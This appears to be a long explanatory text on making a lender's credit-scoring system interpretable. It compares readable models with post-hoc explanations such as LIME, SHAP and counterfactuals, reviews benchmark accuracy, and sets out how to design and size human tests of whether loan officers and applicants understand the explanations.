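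The description of the officers stops the lender from testing only its best analysts. A job title is a rough guide to what someone knows, so it is better to check. Han and colleagues did this by having participants classify the images themselves. The lender could ask a few questions about lending and a few about percentages because, as Broniatowski notes, more numerate people understand such figures better. If the sample leaves out officers who struggle with percentages, the result can't be applied to them.

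If a training course raises the share of officers who succeed from 60% to 90%, this supports only the narrower claim that the system is interpretable to trained officers, and the lender must train each new officer before they use the system. The course should include some false explanations that sound right, since officers' knowledge of lending makes these persuasive. Officers can practise checking an explanation before they accept it, by changing the fact it cites and running the application again.

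The time limit should match the job. An officer who handles forty applications a day cannot spend half an hour on each, so the lender would learn little from an untimed test about how its officers will oversee the system in practice.

A promise about the share of officers who will understand the system is also stronger than "Officers will be right 90% of the time on average." If eight officers out of ten are always right and the other two do no better than a coin toss, the average is 90%, but one officer in five does not understand the system.

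Applicants need a separate requirement, because the lender can select and train its officers but has to explain its refusals to whoever applies. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, it is the applicant who must be able to understand the explanation. The lender should therefore assume no training and only the knowledge that almost any adult borrower has:

> Given only the refusal letter and ten minutes, at least 90% of adults who have applied for credit will correctly name the facts that counted against the applicant and identify which of five listed changes would have led to approval.

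The people in this test should vary in eyesight as well as expertise. For *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people, some with visual impairments, to interpret heatmaps, which use colour to show which parts of an image influenced a model. The visually impaired participants did about as well as the others but were less confident. A colour scheme designed for accessibility did not close the gap in confidence, and sometimes widened it. The lender should test its letters and charts with visually impaired people, even if a designer has already called the materials accessible.

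Asking applicants whether they understood the letter is not enough. Across all participants in the heatmap study, accuracy averaged 51% and confidence averaged 73%, so the lender needs to test understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers. If its officers pass their test and its applicants fail theirs, it can truthfully call the system interpretable to trained loan officers, but it still owes the applicants a better letter.

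## Choosing between a readable model and an added explanation

A lender that must explain its decisions can use a readable model, such as the points score, or keep a complex one and add post-hoc explanations. Those explanations come from a second program that probes the model from outside, so the reasons in a refusal letter can be no more accurate than that program's results.

### Models that people can read

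With enough repayment records, the lender's staff could use them to calculate the points rather than rely on judgement. They could fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, or have a program search for the small set of whole-number points that predicts best. Either way, the reader adds up the points and compares the total with the cut-off.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides the case. The lender's whole policy fits into five:

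1. If the applicant has a missed payment and debts above 40% of income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if they have at least ten years at their address, approve.
3. Otherwise, if they have a missed payment, refuse.
4. Otherwise, if their debts are above 40% of income and they have less than five years at their address, refuse.
5. Otherwise, approve.

Training programs build such lists by trying many rules in many orders and keeping a short list that makes few mistakes on past cases. The reader has to apply the rules in order, because someone who saw only the second rule would think that ten years at an address guaranteed a loan.

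Most programs grow a decision tree greedily. They try every first question, keep the one that best separates people who repaid from people who defaulted, and repeat this within each branch. The best first question doesn't always lead to the best tree, so greedy trees can be larger than they need to be. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, generalized optimal sparse decision trees, that searches for the best small tree as a whole. A tree with at most three questions per applicant has at most eight endings, so a loan officer could keep it on a card.

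An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds the results to a constant: f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. The points score is a simple case. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns more flexible curves by cycling through the features many times, adjusting one curve at a time slightly to reduce the remaining errors. The lender gets one chart per feature. To score an applicant, a reader finds a value on each chart, adds the values to the constant and converts the total into a probability. The readable model that revealed the chest-pain pattern in the pneumonia records was of this general type.

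Additive models can be inaccurate when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the ensemble predicts a 10% risk of default for applicants with neither a missed payment nor high debt, 20% for those with one of these problems, and 60% for those with both. In an additive model that works with odds, as logistic regression does, each problem would multiply the odds of default by 2.25. Both together would give a risk of 36%, far below the ensemble's 60%. An EBM can also include charts for pairs of features, and one such chart would correct the estimate. Readers can follow a few pair charts, but probably not two hundred.

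Billa and colleagues classify small trees as simulatable but explainable boosting machines (EBMs) only as decomposable. A lender that wants officers to work through decisions by hand would need a shorter model, such as a small tree.

### Three ways to explain a complex model

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a refused applicant, the program would:

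1. make up many artificial applicants by changing the real applicant's details
2. run the ensemble on each of them
3. give more weight to those who most resemble the real applicant
4. fit a linear model to the weighted results
5. report the linear model's weights as the explanation.

Considering only those two features, there are four possible applicants. The risk is 60% with both problems, 20% with either one alone and 10% with neither. If we are explaining the prediction for an applicant with both problems, and the weight halves with each change from that applicant, the best-fitting linear model attributes 30 percentage points to each problem. It also predicts a risk of about −3% for an applicant with neither problem, which is impossible, so a straight line fits this part of the ensemble badly.

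SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The winnings here are the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline, and the players are the features. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the share of feature j:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

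Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. v(S) is the average prediction given only the features in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing the applicant's details one at a time, measuring how much the prediction changes when feature j is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so software usually avoids computing every term.

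With two features there are only two orders. If the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, the calculation looks like this:

| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 40 points (20% to 60%) |
| High debt first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 25 points | 25 points |

The shares add up to 50 points, the difference between 60% and 10%. But removing either problem alone lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, a fall of 40 points rather than its 25-point share. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 25%. An applicant who read that the missed payment accounted for 25 points would expect a clean record to lower the risk to 35%, still too high for a loan. In fact the risk would fall to 20%, and the lender would approve the loan.

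*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) explains that SHAP values show the effect of changing a feature only if the model is additive, in which case each value is the height of that feature's own curve. SHAP is therefore easiest to interpret when the lender could have read the model directly. In one of the paper's medical examples, a chart of SHAP values suggests that predicted heart disease risk rises with age, but the patient's prediction actually falls with age because the other features' SHAP values change too.

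Counterfactual search, which produces the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, looks for a small change that would reverse the decision. Someone first decides which features may change and how to measure the size of a change. The program then tries altered versions of the applicant until it finds a close one with a different result. For the applicant who scored 39, a search of the points score would find:

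| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 59 | Refuse |
| Debts at or below 40% of income | 54 | Refuse |
| Six more years at the address | 45 | Refuse |
| No missed payment and one more year at the address | 60 | Approve |
| Debts at or below 40% and six more years at the address | 60 | Approve |
| No missed payment and debts at or below 40% | 74 | Approve |

No single change is enough to get the loan. Even if the applicant proved that the missed payment was a clerical error, they would still fall one point short.

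A readable model can therefore still produce a useless letter. "We refused you because of a missed payment" would be true, but an applicant who acted on it would score 59 and still be refused. The refusal is overdetermined because, with four years at the address, either the missed payment or the high debt would be enough to cause it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of refusals by systems whose rules are fully open, and finds that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still give the person no way to change the outcome.

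For the ensemble, a counterfactual is more useful to the applicant than the SHAP values, since it would correctly show that fixing either problem is enough. But it also leaves out a good deal. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. Her bank refuses her a loan and suggests a balance of $14,000, so she plans to earn a little more and save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't count against her, that a balance above $14,000 is as good as exactly $14,000, and that being 34 makes no difference. A complex model may violate any of these assumptions, and she has no way of knowing whether it does.

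### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin called on researchers to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) quotes her view that post-hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong".

An explanation that matched the ensemble in every case would be an equivalent model, and the lender could use it instead. Any other explanation is wrong about some applicants, and an applicant who sees only their own letter can't tell whether they are one of them.

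This argument works well against LIME, which replaces the ensemble with an approximation. It works less well against a narrow statement that the lender can check exactly, such as "With no missed payment, your predicted risk would have been 20%." That statement is true of the ensemble, and its weakness is that it leaves out nearly everything else about the ensemble.

Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features, such as credit files. Many different models often fit the same records about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large, there is a fair chance that it includes a readable model. That is a reason for the lender to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for the lender's own data.

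### What readable models cost in accuracy

The largest recent comparisons support Rudin in part. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a public benchmark with 51 datasets that they had picked by hand from 1,053. They rate methods on the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint the leaderboard in a report dated 31 October 2026. These are some of the results for the 38 datasets where the task, as in lending, is to sort cases into classes:

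| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | No | 1,929 | 4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees), tuned | No | 1,340 | 20% |
| EBM, tuned | Yes, through its charts | 1,268 | 23% |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,151 | 26% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes, if it has few features | 1,027 | 33% |

How much accuracy the lender gives up by choosing an EBM depends heavily on the alternative. If its ensemble is a random forest, an EBM should do better on about two datasets in three. XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 60% of datasets, and LimiX-2 should beat it on nearly all of them. LimiX-2 is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on a great many tables that can make predictions for a new table after seeing examples from it. Models of this kind filled the top places on the leaderboard in 2026,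 so the gap between the most accurate methods and the readable ones has widened.

Elo measures how often a model wins but not by how much. For two-class tasks, TabArena uses the same ranking score as the pneumonia researchers, with a maximum of 1. If an EBM scored 0.80, removing 23% of its error would raise the score to about 0.85. By the same rough calculation, XGBoost would score about 0.81. A lender might well give up 0.01 for a model it can read, but 0.05 is harder to dismiss. The gap between EBMs and boosted trees is also larger when predicting quantities, such as the amount of a loss. On those tasks XGBoost has 1,422 Elo points and the EBM has 1,105, which implies that XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 86% of datasets.

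TabArena tests each method on random samples of the same data it learned from. A model can therefore score well by using patterns that would fail in use, as with the pneumonia patients. BeyondArena, another benchmark in the report by Cheng and colleagues, includes tests on later periods and on unfamiliar groups. On its 98 classification datasets, tuned linear models and tuned random forests were almost even, scoring 918 and 940. The two benchmarks also differ in the size and type of their data, so the harder tests may not explain the close scores.

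Averages hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal importance. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it fell short by 0.10 and 0.19. Choosing the wrong readable model could lower the score much more. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, while a decision tree scored 0.93 and XGBoost 0.97.

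Billa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For classification, the ranking of methods varied, and a dataset's measurable characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best. So a lender that tries only logistic regression before turning to a black box has hardly tested Rudin's claim. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

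Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that EBMs compete well with XGBoost and random forests, but the results come from the documentation of the software package that provides EBMs. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a 2025 review, cites a study of sixteen biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were less accurate by a limited amount. It also cites a study of public policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But that study also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable, so it does not fully support either side.

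None of these benchmarks includes photographs or recordings. A short points score can't take a million pixels as input, so Rudin's claim about accuracy is much harder to defend for raw images and sound than for credit files.

### How added explanations fail

Explanation methods often disagree. The invented ensemble has only four predictions to explain, and the methods still produce several different figures for the same applicant:

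| Method | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with an applicant who has neither problem | 25 points | 25 points |
| SHAP, compared with an applicant who has high debt but no missed payment | 40 points | 0 points |
| LIME, with weights that halve at each change | 30 points | 30 points |
| LIME, with weights that fall to a tenth at each change | 37 points | 37 points |
| Removing one problem and running the ensemble again | 40 points | 40 points |

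Each figure is the correct result of a different calculation. The applicant, who sees only one, won't know that the lender could choose between them. Even two people who both say they are using SHAP may calculate its values differently. Günther and colleagues fill in unknown features with values from the whole population, while Popoola and Sheppard's definition uses only people who share the applicant's known details. If features are correlated, the results can differ.

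The choice matters most when the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue this on legal, philosophical and technical grounds in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A lender that doesn't want to discuss years at an address could compare each applicant with someone who has lived at their own address for equally long. SHAP would then give that feature a share of zero, however heavily the ensemble relied on it, without anyone altering the model or making an arithmetical mistake.

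Popoola and Sheppard report that researchers have deliberately manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations to hide discrimination. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, some of which look unlike any real person. A dishonest lender could build a model that detects the unrealistic cases and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. In another trick, called fairwashing, a company trains a second model that imitates the first but looks fair, and shows that one to auditors.

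Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons in the same way about different groups. Comparing approval rates can't show this either, because a lender could approve two groups at the same rate while judging them by different criteria.

An explanation's faithfulness is hard to verify, even when the lender is honest. Rerunning the model with a corrected fact, as the board's condition requires, is only a partial check. A letter that gave the SHAP figure of 25 points as the effect of the missed payment would fail this check, because the risk falls by 40 points when the model is rerun without the missed payment. A counterfactual would pass, but only for the exact change tested. An applicant or auditor who cannot run the model can't do even this partial check.

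Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a mathematical account of the problem. It calls an explanation uninformative if a reader who already knows the model's prediction for one applicant can't use the explanation to rule out any of the ways the model might treat other applicants. The paper proves that SHAP values and anchors (rules such as "with a missed payment and debts above 40%, the answer is nearly always no") are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if the reader knows that the model's output can't change too abruptly.

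The paper concludes, much as Rudin does, that useful explanations for every case require a model that is already simple. But the lender's ensemble has 15,000 questions, not an unlimited number, so the theorem doesn't show that explanations of it are worthless. Still, applicants don't know how complicated the ensemble is and can't find out from the letter.

The same research suggests a remedy, which is to make explanations informative by adding information about the model. The explanation cards in Günther and colleagues' 2026 paper state how far an explanation holds. One card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger amount also works, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the result. Without the card, the applicant would have no reason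 to suspect the strange condition about the checking account. For SHAP, a card shows how much the prediction moves when a feature changes, which reveals when the SHAP values are a poor guide.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany have shown mathematically that people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. The description matches a paper by Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Its theorems cover counterfactuals, LIME and anchors but not ordinary SHAP values, although the researchers expect their conclusion to hold for other methods too.

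A lender decides how much risk to accept, so by its own standards a refusal is wrong if the applicant's true probability of repaying, given their correct details, is high enough. People usually hope to expose such an error by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the lender's ensemble model refuses an applicant with debts of 41% of income but would approve an otherwise identical one with debts of 39%. If two people that similar deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the error may be in approving the second applicant, in which case the refusal is correct.

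LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, some nearby prediction is probably inaccurate, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors, like counterfactuals, can show at most that the model gets some similar case wrong. These conclusions all assume that common sense is right, which it sometimes isn't. For example, a lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old is legally an adult.

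Most models make errors somewhere, so evidence of a nearby error is a reason to look further but not to overturn the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger kinds of evidence.

One reason to review a refusal is disagreement among equally good models, such as retrained versions of the ensemble. If six of ten versions refuse the applicant and four approve, at least four are wrong, whichever answer is right. Unless the lender has some reason to trust the version it used, there is a substantial chance that its refusal was wrong.

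A wrong entry in the file is more direct evidence. If the correct entry would have led to approval, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model. Huang notes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors because they focus on what would change the result rather than what the file contains. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data the lender used and run the model a limited number of times with other values.

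The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender can't simply enter this into the ensemble, so somebody has to judge how much it changes the risk. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence, but they acknowledge that lenders would face extra costs and might have to reveal commercial information.

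The lender's records include no borrower with both problems, so the predicted risk of 60% is a guess. SHAP would divide that guess among the applicant's features and LIME would approximate it, but neither would show that it was a guess. Ten retrained versions of the model might well give different predictions for this applicant, which would at least warn the lender that the 60% is unreliable.

A readable model makes a wrong entry easy to spot, but it can also include guesses, such as the lender's cut-off of 60 points.

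### When to use each

A readable model is the better choice when the data are a table of meaningful facts, the decision is serious, and the people affected may want to dispute it. In lending, the case is even stronger if the lender and the applicant have conflicting interests, because applicants can check the reasons without trusting the lender's choice of explanation method. The lender should try several kinds of readable model before concluding that none is accurate enough.

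An organization should also estimate the consequences of any loss of accuracy. Suppose that, with the same number of approvals, 5.0% of borrowers would default under an EBM and 4.6% under the ensemble. On 10,000 loans, that is 40 extra defaults. At €3,000 each, the readable model would cost the lender an extra €120,000, which it can compare with the cost of producing, checking and defending explanations of the ensemble. In medicine, the extra errors might cause deaths, so a much smaller difference in accuracy could justify the black box. In both settings, the figures should come from cases like those the model will decide.

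An added explanation makes more sense when the inputs are images or sound, when a large gain in accuracy holds up on later data, or when the reader is a developer looking for faults. A developer who gets a false lead from SHAP can run another test and discard it, but a refused applicant usually can't. If the lender keeps the ensemble, it should choose the method, its settings and the baseline before it sees individual cases, publish those choices, and state the range over which each explanation holds. It should also rerun the model to check any advice it gives applicants, and let them correct their data and try a few changes of their own.

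The lender can use both kinds of model during development, training the ensemble as a benchmark and using SHAP or LIME to look for patterns the points score misses. If most of the ensemble's advantage comes from one combination, such as a large loan and a short time in the job, staff can add a line for that combination to the points score and test it on new borrowers. A misleading explanation would then waste some of the staff's time, but no applicant would receive it as the reason for a refusal.

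## Testing interpretability with people

The lender still has to find out whether its officers and applicants understand whichever model it chooses. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort such tests into three levels by who takes part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

### Three levels of evaluation

In an application-grounded evaluation, users do their actual job with the system's explanations. Loan officers might use the ensemble's explanations to review disputed refusals, while the lender counts how many they judge correctly. This gives the best evidence because it tests whether the explanations help people do the job they are meant to support, but it is slow and takes up experts' time. A quicker version gives the same officers part of the job, such as checking each explanation against the applicant's file. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want evaluators to compare the system's explanations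 with ones written by people. If an experienced officer's letter helps applicants more than the software's letter, the software's explanations could be improved.

In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, and they need not be the system's real users. The lender could recruit 200 adults online, show them an invented refusal letter and ask what would have changed the decision. This costs much less, and the lender can vary one feature of the letter at a time, such as its length. The result shows whether people can follow the letter, but not whether a real applicant would correct an error in their file.

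In a functionally grounded evaluation, a program computes a proxy for understanding, such as the number of rules in a model, and no people take part. The lender could compare a thousand rule lists this way overnight. But if the count falls from twelve rules to five, the lender learns only that the list is shorter. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that have already been tested with people. They also accept proxies when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

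They ask researchers to claim only what their evidence supports. A lender that has only counted the rules in its model can say that the model is short. To claim that explanations help loan officers catch wrong refusals, it has to watch officers try to catch them.

### What a proxy can miss

Many proxies measure size. Two experiments, both by teams that included Doshi-Velez and Kim, tested how size affects people's ability to use an explanation. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people online and gave them rules about the diets or medicines of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw facts about an alien, a set of two, six or ten rules, and a recommendation. They judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

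Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for a similar experiment that added two tasks, predicting the recommendation and judging whether a changed fact would make a right recommendation wrong or a wrong one right. Both teams also varied how many new concepts the rules defined. For example, a rule might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and later rules would then use that word. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the diet and medicine versions.

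| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 (not significant) |
| Naming a concept instead of writing it out each time | 12 to 15 | 8 to 13 |

None of these changes affected accuracy much. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules mostly made people slower.

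The results support size as a rough proxy for interpretability, since longer rule sets took longer to use. Earlier researchers had used repeated terms as a measure of interpretability, but repetition mattered little here. Counting lines would also miss the larger delay caused by new concepts. If the lender defined a "strained borrower" as someone with a missed payment and high debt, it could shorten several of its rules and still slow its readers down.

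Each extra line added about three times as much time in one experiment as in the other, so a proxy that ranks two rule sets correctly may still be useless for predicting how long people will need. The form of a model matters too. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier credit-scoring study in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with other kinds of model, and other studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

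The lender could validate a proxy by testing officers on ten versions of its rule list and checking whether the number of rules predicts their results. If it does, the lender can use the count to choose among similar lists, but should not rely on it for lists far longer than those tested or for a neural network.

Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of their 900 recruits. They excluded nearly all the others for failing practice questions, because many online participants rush through to get paid. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing rule sets, but the results then describe people who could already read the rules. A lender that wants to show 90% of adults understand its letters cannot drop everyone who fails the practice questions.

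### Choosing the task

The lender can set its participants one of four main tasks:

| Task | What participants do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's decision on a new application | They can anticipate the system |
| Finding a change | Name a change that would have led to approval | They can use an explanation to plan or to contest |
| Spotting errors | Pick out the decisions that the model got wrong | They know when to reject an output |
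| The real decision | Approve or refuse applicants with the model's help | The explanation improves the lender's decisions |

People can do well at one task and poorly at another. When Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to predict the recommendation, and they made more mistakes. An officer who can predict refusals may therefore be unable to tell an applicant how to avoid one. Forward simulation also doesn't test whether the model is right, so an officer who predicts that the ensemble will refuse a reliable borrower is marked correct if it does.

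A lender with several models should test whether officers mix them up. If it scores car loans and mortgages differently, officers might apply the car-loan rules to mortgages, and a test on car loans alone would not reveal the mistake. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) taught people about one model and then a related one, for example models of heart disease risk and diabetes risk. People understood the second model best when its explanation described how its weights differed from those of the first, though this explanation took more mental effort than simpler ones.

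### Predicting a model without catching its errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that people can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions for almost all of them, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

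In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. The eight-feature model with visible weights was the hardest to predict. It was harder than the same model shown as a black box, so showing people more of a model can make it harder to simulate.

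Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the black-box model with eight features. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model's estimates were more accurate on average than the ones people made after adjusting them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same results.

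In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and the difference in error correction disappeared. The researchers suspected that visible weights had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making their own estimate first had drawn attention to it. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half the participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights did worse again when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

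Readable models can still help people find errors. The researchers chose the strange apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. But reading a model before use, with time to think about where it will fail, is a different task from noticing a failure while processing cases. The participants were also laypeople with nothing at stake, and loan officers might notice more. The lender can't assume that they will, so it could copy the remedy. Its records include no borrower with both a missed payment and high debt, so the officer's screen could display a warning for any such applicant.

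### Comparison groups and baselines

The apartment experiments are a good template for the lender's own test. The lender should randomly assign officers to see an explanation or not, and give both groups the same applications and decisions. Using different people for each condition prevents what they learn in one from affecting how they respond in the other. In a pilot, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price just before showing them the model's prediction. People who saw the clear two-feature model soon gave estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments.

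The choice of comparison group can decide the result. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the prediction alone. If scores are normally distributed, the smaller difference means that a random person with the explanation would outscore a random person with only the prediction about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. If the lender compares officers who have the ensemble and its explanations with officers who have neither, it will mostly measure the value of the ensemble.

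The test also needs a baseline score for people who don't understand the model. Suppose the lender's model refuses 70% of applicants. In a forward-simulation test, an officer who always answers "refuse" will be right about 70% of the time, so a score of 72% is almost no evidence that an officer understands the model.

This can also undermine a strict pass mark, such as the lender's requirement of 17 correct answers out of 20. If the lender draws 20 applications at random, there is an 11% chance that at least 17 will be refusals, and then any officer who always answers "refuse" will pass. With ten refusals and ten approvals, that officer scores only 10, and someone who tosses a coin has about one chance in 800 of passing. Narayanan and colleagues balanced their questions this way.

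A test with equal numbers of refusals and approvals does not match the lender's real applications, so its overall score can differ from officers' accuracy in practice. The lender should therefore report accuracy on refusals and approvals separately. If officers predict 90% of refusals and 60% of approvals correctly, they score 75% on the balanced test, but they would be right 81% of the time (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60%) on the lender's usual mix of 70% refusals and 30% approvals.

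In a test of the real decision, another baseline is how well the model does alone. Officers may do better with an explanation than without one but still do worse than the ensemble would alone, as the apartment buyers did.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose officers without an explanation predict 70% of decisions correctly, and the lender wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The usual formula for the number of answers in each group is:

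n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.80 and p is their average, 0.75. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is about 293 answers per group. For a rise from 70% to 75%, the lender would need about 1,250, so a test big enough to detect a large improvement can easily miss a modest one.

The formula assumes independent answers. If 15 officers answer 20 questions each, the lender has 300 answers but not 300 independent ones, because an officer who misunderstands the model will get many questions wrong. If two answers from the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the lender needs 293 × (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 850, answers in each group, which takes 43 officers instead of 15. The lender must also account for multiple answers from the same person in its analysis, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh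 and colleagues did.

A pass mark for individuals requires a different calculation. The lender promised that at least 90% of its trained officers would pass. If exactly 90% of them could pass, a random sample of 29 would all pass less than 5% of the time, so 29 passes out of 29 is good evidence that the true share is higher. To allow for one failure, the lender needs 45 passes out of 46 for equally good evidence, and it must choose the sample size before it starts. Eighteen passes out of 20 would match the promised share but would not rule out a much lower one.

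Before the test, the lender should also write down the pass mark and the rules for excluding participants. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment, the exclusion of participants after assignment and the lack of a published plan. In the low-risk studies, explanations improved on the AI's prediction alone by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In the four high-risk studies, the improvement was 0.28. Careless methods may therefore account for some of the reported benefit.

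### Why opinions are weak evidence

It is much easier to ask officers whether they understand the model, but what people report can differ from what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people with the clear two-feature model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box, yet they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. If the lender had asked only about confidence, it could have taken the first result as a success.

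People's opinions can also fail to reflect a real improvement. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people who couldn't read Kannada, an Indian script, to judge whether a model had identified handwritten Kannada digits correctly. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. The explanation for each prediction was three examples of the digit the model had named. One group saw the examples closest to the image in question, and the other saw more typical ones.

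The group with typical examples made correct judgements 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. But the two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction. Both groups saw examples, so the experiment shows which explanation was better but not whether either was better than none.

Ratings are still useful for measuring effort. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, people's difficulty ratings largely followed their response times, though they may also have disliked slow questions because these lowered their hourly pay. Officers who find an explanation tiresome may stop reading it, so the lender should ask how difficult they find it, but not count their answers towards the pass mark.

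### Whether explanations improve decisions

In the apartment and alien experiments, researchers showed people simple models and rules directly. More recent studies mostly test added explanations, which have a small benefit on average. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations, so a small study that finds no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

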